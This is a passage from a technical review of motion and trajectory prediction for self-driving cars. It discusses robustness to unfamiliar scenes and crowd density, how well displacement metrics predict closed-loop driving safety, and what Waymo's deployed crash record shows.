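### Pedestrian crowds

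Pedestrian studies make larger changes to density, but mostly in simulation. *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics* (2022) introduced a predictor that combines a neural network with a social-force model. The paper trained this and other predictors on drone recordings with few people, then used them to steer between 50 and 200 simulated people through one of the recorded places. The combined model had the lowest collision rate at every density.

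Models with built-in social forces also did better in a similar test in *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023), although one model's collision rate jumped to 2% at the highest density. If that rate is a share of all possible pairs, 2% of the 19,900 pairs among 200 people would be about 400 collisions, with each person involved in four on average.

The simulated people in these tests have no recorded futures to compare with, so the tests can't measure how much accuracy a predictor loses. The crowded simulations by Rahimi and colleagues can measure this because they include true paths, but their interactions are also harder. Korbmacher and colleagues compared physics-based models with neural networks on real crowds at different densities, and they consider the choice of metric a crucial problem at high density. Displacement error is a poor guide there,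 as it is in slow traffic, because people in a packed corridor barely move, and a forecast can be within half a metre of the truth and still put two of them in the same place.

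## What helps predictors in unfamiliar scenes?

Representing motion as smooth curves has the clearest support. When researchers trained networks on one driving dataset and tested them on another, a network that represented motion this way lost the least accuracy, but its final error was still about a third higher than if it had trained on the dataset used for testing. Training a network to ignore irrelevant agents can halve how much its predictions change when those agents are removed, but in the main test the ordinary network was more accurate even after the removal. Software can also try to detect unfamiliar scenes and switch to a simpler predictor. A detector from 2026 gives an unfamiliar scene a higher novelty score than a familiar one 70% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hardly any of these experiments vary agent density on its own.

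### Swapping out spurious features

An invariance penalty discourages features whose link to future motion varies between places. *CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) intervenes more directly by changing the suspect features during training. Its vehicle predictor splits its internal summary of a scene into an invariant part, meant to hold the causes of the motion, and a variant part, for features that only correlate with it. Training replaces the variant part with artificial values and teaches the network to make the same forecast.

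*CaDeT* derives the artificial values from the training data. According to its supplement, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of the variant features over a small batch of scenes, estimates how uncertain these two statistics are, and uses that uncertainty to simulate shifts. If one variant feature rises with the number of agents, for example, the network receives the same scene with higher and lower values of that feature, as if the street were busier or quieter, while the correct forecast stays the same.

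Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on two large driving datasets and significantly better robustness to various distribution shifts. The approach depends on splitting features correctly into invariant and variant parts. Swapping does not change a spurious feature that ends up in the invariant part, so the network can still rely on it. The network also learns to ignore useful information, such as how fast people drive in heavy traffic, if it ends up in the variant part.

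Bagi and colleagues developed generative causal representation learning to predict pedestrians' paths. It learns one set of features for what holds everywhere and another for the motion style of each place. The network has to reconstruct the observed path from these features as well as predict the future one, which makes it less likely to discard information about style. Bagi and colleagues report substantially lower errors than earlier predictors in unfamiliar settings. Their causal diagram has no separate category for purely spurious features, so the method is better suited to changes in style than to misleading cues.

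### Learning which agents matter

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, apply the same idea to whole agents. Their vehicle predictor, CRiTIC, first encodes each agent separately. An additional network then compares every pair of agents and estimates a link $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for how much agent $j$ influences agent $i$. The links control the attention mechanism:

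$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\big(e_{ij}\,v_j+\alpha\,(1-e_{ij})\,n_j\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention weight, $v_j$ the information from agent $j$, $n_j$ random noise and $\alpha$ the noise level. If a neighbour has an attention weight of 0.4 and a link of 0.25, its information has a weight of 0.1 and the noise has a weight of 0.3$\alpha$. After training, $\alpha$ is zero.

Without an extra loss, the network could set every link to one. The loss pulls the share of links towards a low target, so the network has to limit its links to the agents that help most. A second task hides part of some agents' encoded motion and trains the network to reconstruct it from the agents linked to them. During driving, a threshold turns each link into a yes or no, and developers can choose how many links to keep.

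Ahmadi and colleagues used the deletion test and the human labels of Roelofs and colleagues. CRiTIC builds on MTR, so MTR is the natural comparison. The table gives minADE in metres for the recording car.

| Network | All agents present | Irrelevant agents deleted | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 (22%) |
| CRiTIC, keeping 20% of links | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 (16%) |
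| CRiTIC, keeping 4% of links | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 (10%) |

The paper's main result is that the relative change falls by 54% with 4% of the links. CRiTIC's forecasts are more consistent in this test but less accurate than MTR's. Its error is 15% higher with all agents present and remains higher after the deletion. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a network that ignored every other agent would be perfectly robust, so they treat the number of links as a trade-off between robustness and attention to other agents.

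The loss in accuracy need not be this large. On the standard Waymo benchmark, where the networks predict other road users, CRiTIC and MTR are nearly equal, with minADE of 0.603 and 0.605 metres. Ahmadi and colleagues also tested CRiTIC with parts removed, which may be the fairest comparison. Deleting irrelevant agents changed the error by 23.6% without the link network and 15.7% with it, while adding the network raised the ordinary error by only 1.5%. The reconstruction task reduced the change slightly more, to 15.4%.

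The estimated links agree only partly with the human labels. They identify causal agents with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.37. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.13 because labellers marked about 13% of agents as causal. The links are therefore better than chance, but some of the robustness probably comes from attending less to all agents.

CRiTIC also had a slightly lower average error than MTR in new locations on INTERACTION, a dataset of vehicle traffic from 11 locations around the world. The average errors there were 0.39 metres for CRiTIC and 0.42 for MTR, and both had a final error of 1.07 metres. CRiTIC's average error rose less between training and test locations, by 0.20 metres against 0.28 for MTR, but mostly because its error in the training locations was higher, at 0.19 metres against 0.14.

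### Building in smooth motion

A network's structure can also rule out some errors before training starts. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) tests a small network called EP ("Everything Polynomial"), which describes past paths, lanes and predictions as smooth curves. Five seconds of past motion at ten positions per second takes 100 numbers to record, but EP receives only the 12 that define a fifth-degree curve. It predicts position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. These six predictions and the current position determine a sixth-degree curve for the future path.

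Such a curve can't follow the small errors in recorded positions, so the network can't learn to rely on them. Cars and people have inertia, so the restriction should hold in any city, whereas a pattern learned from one company's sensors may not.

EP has two versions. EP-F predicts six possible paths for the target agent and one for every other agent. EP-Q predicts six for every agent and weights all agents equally in training. Forecast-MAE and QCNet, two larger networks that work with sequences of points, differ in the same way, so each can be compared with the version of EP that matches it.

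Argoverse 2 and Waymo record different data, so Yao and colleagues first standardized the two datasets. They gave every network five seconds of history and a map with only lane centres and crosswalks, and scored its forecasts over 4.1 seconds. The target could be a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The table gives the error in final position in metres, first for the most likely path and then for the best of six. It includes updated results from Yao's thesis.

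| Network (parameters) | Argoverse 2, trained on Argoverse 2 | Waymo, trained on Argoverse 2 | Waymo, trained on Waymo | Argoverse 2, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet (7.6 million) | 2.30 / 0.70 | 3.37 / 1.02 | 2.18 / 0.70 | 4.21 / 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE (1.9 million) | 2.46 / 0.79 | 4.34 / 1.54 | 2.32 / 0.83 | 4.07 / 1.37 |
| EP-F (0.3 million) | 2.56 / 0.87 | 3.45 / 1.38 | 2.16 / 0.82 | 3.72 / 1.33 |
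| EP-Q (0.3 million) | 2.83 / 0.92 | 2.94 / 1.15 | 2.16 / 0.80 | 3.61 / 1.20 |

EP-Q's single-path error rose by 4% from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, compared with 46% for QCNet and 76% for Forecast-MAE. EP-Q had the highest error of the four predictors on the familiar Argoverse 2 scenes and the lowest on the unfamiliar Waymo scenes. With six predicted paths, however, QCNet had the lowest error on Waymo (1.02 metres against 1.15).

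In the other direction, all four networks transferred poorly. EP-Q's single-path error rose by 68% and QCNet's by 93%. Yao and colleagues had expected the opposite, because Waymo provides more than twice as many training examples. They suggest two reasons:

- Waymo's makers chose moments when something difficult was about to happen. Extending the history from 1.1 to 5 seconds puts many of those moments in the past, so the networks train on easier forecasts and then face harder ones.
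- Argoverse 2 has noisier positions. Smooth curves may help a network that trains on noisy data and meets clean data, but not the reverse.

Yao adds a third explanation, that all the networks used training settings tuned for Argoverse 2. No controlled test supports any of the three.

Part of the asymmetry may come from comparing errors on different test scenes. If Argoverse 2 scenes are harder, any network's error will rise when it is tested on them. Comparing networks on the same scenes avoids this problem. On Argoverse 2 scenes, training on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raises EP-Q's single-path error by 28%. On Waymo scenes, training on Argoverse 2 instead of Waymo raises it by 36%. The corresponding increases are 45% and 60% for EP-F, and 66% and 87% for Forecast-MAE. So for three of the four networks, training on Waymo transfers slightly better, as Yao and colleagues originally expected.

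QCNet is the exception, with 83% and 54%. It is also the only network whose original design the researchers had to change for training on Waymo, where it ran out of memory until they limited it to 50 agents and 150 map elements per scene. The same-scene comparison may also put the networks trained on Argoverse 2 at a slight disadvantage, because they learned to predict six seconds and the comparison covers 4.1. EP-Q still loses the least in both directions, but its loss is about a third rather than 4%.

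The curves explain only part of EP-Q's advantage. When the networks trained only on the target agent, moving from Argoverse 2 to Waymo raised the single-path error by 36% for EP and 72% for QCNet. Training equally on every agent reduced these figures to 4% and 46%, probably because the other agents are a more ordinary and more varied sample of traffic than the hand-picked targets. Training this way helped EP but not QCNet in the move from Waymo to Argoverse 2.

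### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

If a predictor can't be reliable everywhere, the driving system could at least notice when it is out of its depth. The obvious sign is a large prediction error, but the system can't measure that until the future has happened. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use the part of the path that has already happened:

1. They take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, so its normal forecasts stay the same.
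2. They split each observed path in half, and stretch the halves by interpolation to the lengths the network normally receives and predicts.
3. They train a second decoder to predict the later half from the encoder's summary of the earlier half.
4. On the road, they compare this prediction with the observed later half and compute the loss $L_{\text{past}}$, the negative log-likelihood.
5. They compute how strongly the loss would react to a change in $h$, the input to the decoder's last layer.

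The length of this gradient is the warning score:

$$S=\lVert\nabla_h L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2$$

The gradient works much better than the loss, perhaps because it increases more sharply for confident mistakes. For a Gaussian prediction that misses by 1 metre, reducing the standard deviation from 2 metres to 0.5 metres raises the loss only from 0.82 to 1.31 (leaving out a constant), but raises the size of its gradient with respect to the predicted position from 0.25 to 4.

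De Vita and colleagues measure detection with AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one. On Shifts, a vehicle dataset whose test scenes include new cities, rain and snow, their method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the loss as the score gave 51.0%. On Argoverse, they removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and tested whether the method could detect them.

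| Manoeuvre missing from training | Best of three standard detectors | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Driving above the median top speed | 70.8% | 79.2% |

An AUROC of 71% is weak for detecting unfamiliar scenes. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 10% of familiar scenes would catch only about 31% of unfamiliar ones. With an AUROC of 79%, it would catch about 45%.

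On Argoverse, unfamiliar samples often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the Shifts result, and the results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after the removal of so many paths. A developer can't set a useful threshold without knowing in advance whether unfamiliar scenes will raise or lower the score.

The detector did much better in a simple driving simulator, where it monitored a learned driving policy to detect collisions one second ahead. It reached 96% at intersections and roundabouts, and took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step. A vehicle about to crash probably moves unlike anything in the collision-free training episodes, which makes it easier to recognise than a vehicle driving normally in a new city.

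### Falling back on a simpler predictor

A warning that a scene is unfamiliar helps only if the system has a better forecast to switch to. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) pairs a neural network with a constant-velocity model, which extends the car's current motion. A router scores both forecasts and passes on the higher-scoring one.

The researchers train the router alongside the neural network. For each training scene, they check which forecast came closer to the recorded path and adjust the router to score that forecast higher. The network's forecasts are poor early in training, so the router learns from many examples of the network's errors. The finished network wouldn't produce as many on familiar data.

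The table gives minADE in metres for vehicles, with MTR as the neural network.

| Predictor | Argoverse, trained on Waymo | Waymo, trained on Argoverse |
|---|---|---|
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MTR | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity (no training) | 3.27 | 6.57 |
| Switching by disagreement among three MTRs | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Switching by learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |

The router beat both of its predictors in both directions. On Argoverse it cut MTR's error by 56%, but constant velocity alone would have cut it by 52%, so choosing between the two added little. On Waymo, where constant velocity is the worse predictor, the router still cut MTR's error by 12%, which is better evidence that it can pick the more accurate forecast. Switching predictors whenever three separately trained MTR networks disagreed did worse on Waymo than using MTR alone.

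MTR's error on Argoverse in this test is suspiciously large, about seventeen times that of an MTR trained there. Yao and colleagues matched the history length and map content of their two datasets before testing, and their networks' best-of-six errors at most doubled on the other dataset. Differences in how the datasets record scenes may therefore explain much of MTR's failure, and correcting them would help more than a fallback.

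On familiar data the router made forecasts slightly worse, because it sometimes picked the less accurate one. Its output also can't be more accurate than the better of its two candidates, and an average error of 3 metres is still far too large for a planner to rely on. Unlike the detector of De Vita and colleagues, Li and colleagues' router learns to detect inaccurate forecasts and not just unusual scenes. An unfamiliar straight road, for example, may be easy to predict, in which case there is no reason to switch.

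### More data and larger networks

More data from the same source makes predictors less sensitive to irrelevant agents, as Roelofs and colleagues found with MultiPath++. In the same-scene comparison, predictors transferred better from Waymo than from Argoverse 2. This is also consistent with a benefit from more data, although the two datasets differ in much more than size.

Extra training examples can also make predictions worse. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024), an earlier study of the EP network, added mirror images of the training scenes, in which left turns become right turns. EP-F's final error fell from 2.56 to 2.50 metres on Argoverse 2 but rose from 3.45 to 3.53 on Waymo. These changes are small, but a developer who tested only on Argoverse 2 would have concluded that the mirrored scenes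 helped.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether EP transfers well only because it is small. They shrank QCNet to 0.4 million parameters and Forecast-MAE to 0.3 million, and both remained less robust than EP. The small QCNet also had higher best-of-six errors than EP on Waymo, while the full-size QCNet had lower ones, so QCNet's larger size seems to have helped it in unfamiliar scenes. All these networks have fewer than 8 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about much larger models.

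In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues argue that every dataset covers only a narrow part of real behaviour, and that good motion data is scarce compared with text and images. They propose a cycle in which a deployed system detects unfamiliar scenes, switches to a safe fallback and stores the new data for the next round of training. If the detector missed an unfamiliar scene, the system would get no warning, and the scene would also be less likely to reach the training set.

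### Remedies tested on density

CRiTIC's deletion test changes the number of agents directly, but only by removing them. CRiTIC's mechanism may also be less suited to crowds than it appears. The network computes attention weights over all agents before it applies the links, and by the formula above it doesn't redistribute the blocked weight to the other agents. In the earlier example with 60 irrelevant agents, blocking them would remove their information but leave the one relevant neighbour with only 25% of the attention, unless later layers learned to compensate.

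Agent density also differs between Argoverse 2 and Waymo, but so do the roads, the sensors and the choice of targets. EP considers only the 50 agents closest to the target. This gives it some protection in very crowded scenes because it ignores vehicles farther away, such as those in a car park. Yao and colleagues did not test the effect of this limit separately.

De Vita and colleagues tested their detector across cities, weather, manoeuvres and speeds. Its score depends on how well the network predicts one agent's recent path, so a large number of parked cars might distort the forecast without raising the score. Li and colleagues tested their ensemble only on a change of dataset. Their constant-velocity model ignores other agents, so density doesn't affect it, but it also can't predict that a car will brake for a queue.

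Two remedies described earlier lowered errors in denser scenes. Rahimi and colleagues' ranking loss did so in simulated pedestrian crowds, and Yang and colleagues did so for vehicle predictors by adding artificial dense traffic to their training data.

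## When does a bad prediction make driving unsafe?

A bad prediction is dangerous when it concerns a road user whose path will meet the car's own, and the planner doesn't get a better forecast in time to brake or steer clear. Average displacement error measures neither condition, and in simulation it is a poor guide to how well a car drives. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested a range of predictors with two planners. The better planner had fewer collisions with every predictor, and about two thirds fewer on average. According to Waymo's analysis, its deployed cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). That limits how much harm prediction errors can be causing where Waymo operates, but it doesn't show how accurate the predictor is.

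### Two errors of the same size

Two prediction errors of the same size can have different effects on safety. Suppose a self-driving car travels at 15 metres per second, and a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane travels at 10 metres per second. The predictor expects the slower car to stay in its lane, but that car moves 2 metres sideways. If the cars are 1.8 metres wide and the lanes 3.5 metres, the slower car now overlaps the self-driving car's path by 30 centimetres, and they will crash within four seconds if neither car reacts. Far ahead, another car drifts 2 metres towards an exit when the predictor expected it to go straight on. This forecast also has a final error of 2 metres, but the error does not affect the self-driving car.

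The planner gets a new forecast several times a second, so the danger depends on how long the error lasts. To match the slower car's speed before touching it, the self-driving car has to brake at

$$a=\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2d}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in speed and $d$ the remaining gap. With a correct forecast from the start, gentle braking of 0.6 metres per second squared is enough. If the planner learns of the lane change after two seconds, the gap is 10 metres and the car needs 1.3. After three and a half seconds it needs 5, which is hard braking.

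The direction of the error also matters. If the predictor had wrongly expected the slower car to cut in, the self-driving car would only have braked unnecessarily. The driver of the slower car may also notice the self-driving car and move back, which prevents the crash and makes the original forecast right after all.

Some measures try to give dangerous errors more weight. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) uses human driving to learn a function that rates possible plans. It then calculates how much the rating would change if an agent's predicted position changed slightly, and gives more weight to errors about agents with more influence. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a similar idea in training. Such weights can fail if they depend only on the predicted positions. In the example, the predictor wrongly keeps the car in the next lane,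 so the car may seem to have little influence on the plan and the error may get little weight.

### Connecting a predictor to a planner

Benchmarks compare forecasts with recordings, which researchers call open-loop testing. In a closed-loop test, the planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated car, and the next forecast starts from wherever that car ends up.

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a traffic simulator called SUMMIT. Two predictors extended an agent's current speed or acceleration, two searched for similar recorded paths, and four were neural networks (LSTM, Social LSTM, HiVT and LaneGCN). The RVO planner treated the forecast as certain and planned only a short way ahead, while the DESPOT planner allowed for uncertainty and for other agents' reactions. The driving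 score combined speed, smoothness and how rarely another agent came within a metre of the car.

Average error on a fixed dataset from the same simulator had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with less accurate predictors. Errors measured during the simulated drives were a much better indicator of the score. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to a "dynamics gap". Changing the predictor changes how the car drives and how other road users respond, which creates situations that the fixed dataset doesn't contain. They calculate that this gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance with RVO, and 70.3% with DESPOT.

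These percentages are less reliable than they seem. Each appears to be the change in correlation as a share of the change needed to reach a perfect correlation of −1. If so, the correlation went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could easily be chance. By the same calculation, scoring several predicted paths instead of one accounts for 70% of the mismatch with RVO, so the shares overlap and can't all be separate causes. The errors and the driving scores also come from the same drives, so easy traffic would improve both.

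The predictor's speed also affected driving performance. When the simulation ran in real time with the DESPOT planner, the constant-velocity model scored 0.753 and HiVT, an attention-based network that takes 24 milliseconds per forecast, scored 0.616. When the simulation ran at a thirtieth of real-time speed, which gave the planner far more time to compute, HiVT scored 0.753 and constant velocity 0.761. Faster hardware would therefore remove most of the difference, although HiVT did not outperform the simpler model even with the extra time.

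### The planner can matter more than the predictor

Bouzidi and colleagues trained three newer networks, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, and a smaller version of each on four driving datasets. They then tested them with two planners in 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan. One planner used only the most likely path for each agent. The other, a contingency planner, kept several plans ready for different predicted futures and delayed choosing between them. The table gives minADE with six modes during the simulated drives, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, and nuPlan's overall driving score, which runs from 0 to 1.

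| Predictor | Error | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer, small | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR, small | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
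| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| AutoBot, small | 1.18 m | 14% | 4% | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion models | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Even with perfect forecasts, the single-path planner caused a collision in 12% of scenes. Averaged over all rows, the collision rate was 13.8% with the single-path planner and 4.8% with the contingency planner. Differences between predictors are much harder to interpret, because with 50 scenes, one collision changes the rate by 2 percentage points. With the contingency planner, the small MTR's apparent advantage over the full version comes from three scenes.

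Accuracy did matter up to a point. With the contingency planner, the simple motion models scored lowest, and driving got worse once the average error exceeded about 1.3 metres. Reducing the error below that brought little benefit. The top 20 entries on the Waymo leaderboard differ by only 8 centimetres, so their ranking is probably a poor guide to how a car would drive with them. A predictor with a low average error can also still make the rare large errors that cause crashes.

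The single-path planner did badly with AutoBot, and Bouzidi and colleagues suggest this is because AutoBot's most likely path keeps changing from one moment to the next, which forces the planner to change course repeatedly. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such instability and driving quality, so how much the instability matters may depend on the planner. A benchmark that evaluates only one forecast per scene can't detect it.

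The recorded traffic in the nuPlan test did not react to the simulated car, which makes the comparison between predictors fairer but leaves out the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

### Can a lower error go with worse driving?

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared prediction error with driving performance across 9,059 nuScenes scenarios. They trained MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer on Waymo data and connected each to the same planner. The table shows how prediction error correlates with overall driving performance, which combines safety, comfort and efficiency. Da and colleagues reversed the sign of the errors, so a positive value means more accurate predictions went with better driving.

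| Measure | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| FDE | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| minADE | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.39 |
| minFDE | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| Combined score of Da and colleagues | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Larger forecast errors went with better driving on all the standard measures. These correlations compare different scenes for the same predictor, so they don't show that bad forecasts improve driving. On an open road, cars move fast, so errors in metres are large, but the self-driving car also makes good progress. In slow, crowded traffic, errors are small and the car often has to brake. Larger errors could therefore go with better driving even if every improvement in a forecast helped. For collisions alone, the correlation with average error was between 0.02 and 0.12 in magnitude, so average error provided almost no information about safety.

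The combined score rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of predicted paths in critical ones. Higher scores tend to go with better driving, but the correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in driving performance.

Planners have a similar problem with their own displacement error, the distance between the path they plan and the one a human drove. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for seven planners and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the closed-loop driving score, which is not statistically significant. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's table gives −0.14. A score that checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score across eight planners.

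That 0.90 is encouraging, but the closed-loop score also penalizes slow driving. Among the parts of the open-loop score, progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score, at 0.83, while avoiding collisions had only 0.45. A measure can therefore predict the closed-loop score well without being much use for predicting crashes. The paper also cites work by a Waymo team in which networks with lower open-loop loss had fewer closed-loop failures, as long as they shared the same basic design. Displacement error may be a reasonable guide for improving one network but a poor one for choosing between different kinds.

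### Same scores, different decisions

Two forecasts can have identical errors for every agent and still lead a planner to different choices. Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, tested this with a small joint predictor on 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes. Each of its predictions pairs a path for the self-driving car with a future for the surrounding traffic, such as the car going while the cross traffic waits. For comparison, Wang combined every learned path for the car with every learned traffic future. This kept each agent's paths and their probabilities the same but removed the link between the car's path and the traffic, as in a marginal forecast.

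The planner rated about 15 candidate paths per scene. For each candidate, it multiplied the probability of a predicted scene by $\exp(-d/\tau)$, where $d$ is the average distance between the candidate and the car's path in that scene. A scene whose path is 4 metres from the candidate keeps 37% of its weight when $\tau$ is 4 metres, but 2% when $\tau$ is 1 metre. With the smaller $\tau$, the rating therefore depends much more on scenes in which the car's path is close to the candidate.

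Removing the pairing changed the planner's choice in 3.0% of cases with $\tau$ = 4 metres and 8.1% with $\tau$ = 1 metre. At the stricter setting, the relative costs of the candidates changed in 87.9% of cases, but mostly for paths the planner would have rejected anyway. Incompatible futures therefore affect decisions far less often than they affect forecasts.

The experiment doesn't show that the original pairing led to better choices. Differences in the outcome measure were too uncertain to favour either version at $\tau$ = 4 metres, and removing the pairing also changed how strongly the planner concentrated on a few traffic futures. Wang scored the chosen paths against recorded traffic, which can't give way to a car that takes a different path. Correctly predicting that others would yield could therefore bring no benefit in this test.

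### New cities and disturbed control

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested complete planners, rather than predictors alone, in unfamiliar places. Each planner receives the positions of the surrounding agents and decides where the car should go, so a failure may come from a wrong expectation about other people, a poor choice of path, or both.

The four learned planners were trained on nuPlan's American and Singaporean roads, and the fifth follows hand-written rules. Canevaro and colleagues converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 test scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan usually has. In the results below, the other road users replay their recorded motion. Scores run from 0 to 100, and progress is measured against that of the recorded human driver.

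| Planner | Method | nuPlan score | New cities | Munich | At-fault collisions, new cities | Progress, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 57.0 | 10.8% | 50% |
| PlanTF | Imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 14.0% | 36% |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 11.0% | 39% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 21.5 | 21.1% | 49% |
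| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 57.6 | 10.8% | 83% |

Much of the lost score comes from cars that hardly move. PDM-Closed and CaRL had the same collision rate, but CaRL made far more progress and scored 24.5 points higher. Driving too cautiously is a problem, but a different one from hitting people.

Some planners hit people or other vehicles in crowded scenes. In one right turn among many pedestrians, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and collided, PLUTO and CaRL gave way, and PlanTF failed to start moving. In the densest example, all five failed. Diffusion Planner's score was 76% lower in Munich than on nuPlan, which Canevaro and colleagues attribute to the complex pedestrian interactions there. Density may well be a cause, but road layout and local driving habits also differed, and the paper leaves separating these factors to future work. PDM-Closed, PlanTF and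 PLUTO scored lowest in Sindelfingen, not Munich.

Scores also depended heavily on how the surrounding traffic was simulated. When the other vehicles reacted to the car, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, but the score for the recorded human drives fell from 90.7 to 71.6, with at-fault collisions in about 22% of scenarios. Those people did not crash in reality, so the simulated drivers must have caused some of the collisions in this mode.

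In a separate test, Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's acceleration and steering. Under the strongest disturbance that persisted over several time steps, PlanTF's score on nuPlan fell from 84.3 to 42.7 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.9 to 52.9, while CaRL's fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. Forecasts of other agents contributed little to these drops, because the disturbance acted on the car's own controls. The test shows that a planner can fail by drifting out of its lane even when nothing unusual happens around it.

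### The record of deployed cars

Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Sataua reports that the company found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than for comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but Waymo's figure counts only injury crashes.

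This record limits how much harm can be attributed to prediction errors. The total crash rate includes crashes caused by bad forecasts, so if the total is far below the human rate, the rate of crashes caused by bad forecasts must be too. Laboratory results in simulated or altered scenes don't contradict this, since most of them measure how often a system fails under difficult conditions without measuring how often those conditions occur.

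The record can't show that the predictor is accurate, because good sensors, a cautious planner or a timely correction may have kept bad forecasts from causing crashes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls using several types of sensor indispensable. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that remote staff can also help the cars and that the software changes constantly. Many versions of the system therefore drove the 270 million miles, and the current predictor is only one part of that system.

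Rare failures can also be hard to see in an overall crash rate. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, cars would have about 64 crashes in 50 million miles. If a weakness in very crowded scenes caused three of them, fixing it would lower the rate only to 1.22. An attack would be even harder to find in these figures, and they provide no evidence about attacks that nobody has tried on the cars.

Crash statistics miss some dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They may not be prediction failures, because a car can forecast every vehicle's path correctly and still fail to recognise that a road is closed. To isolate the predictor's contribution, a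 company would have to compare its stored forecasts with what other road users then did, especially before hard braking and near misses, and rerun the planner with the correct paths.
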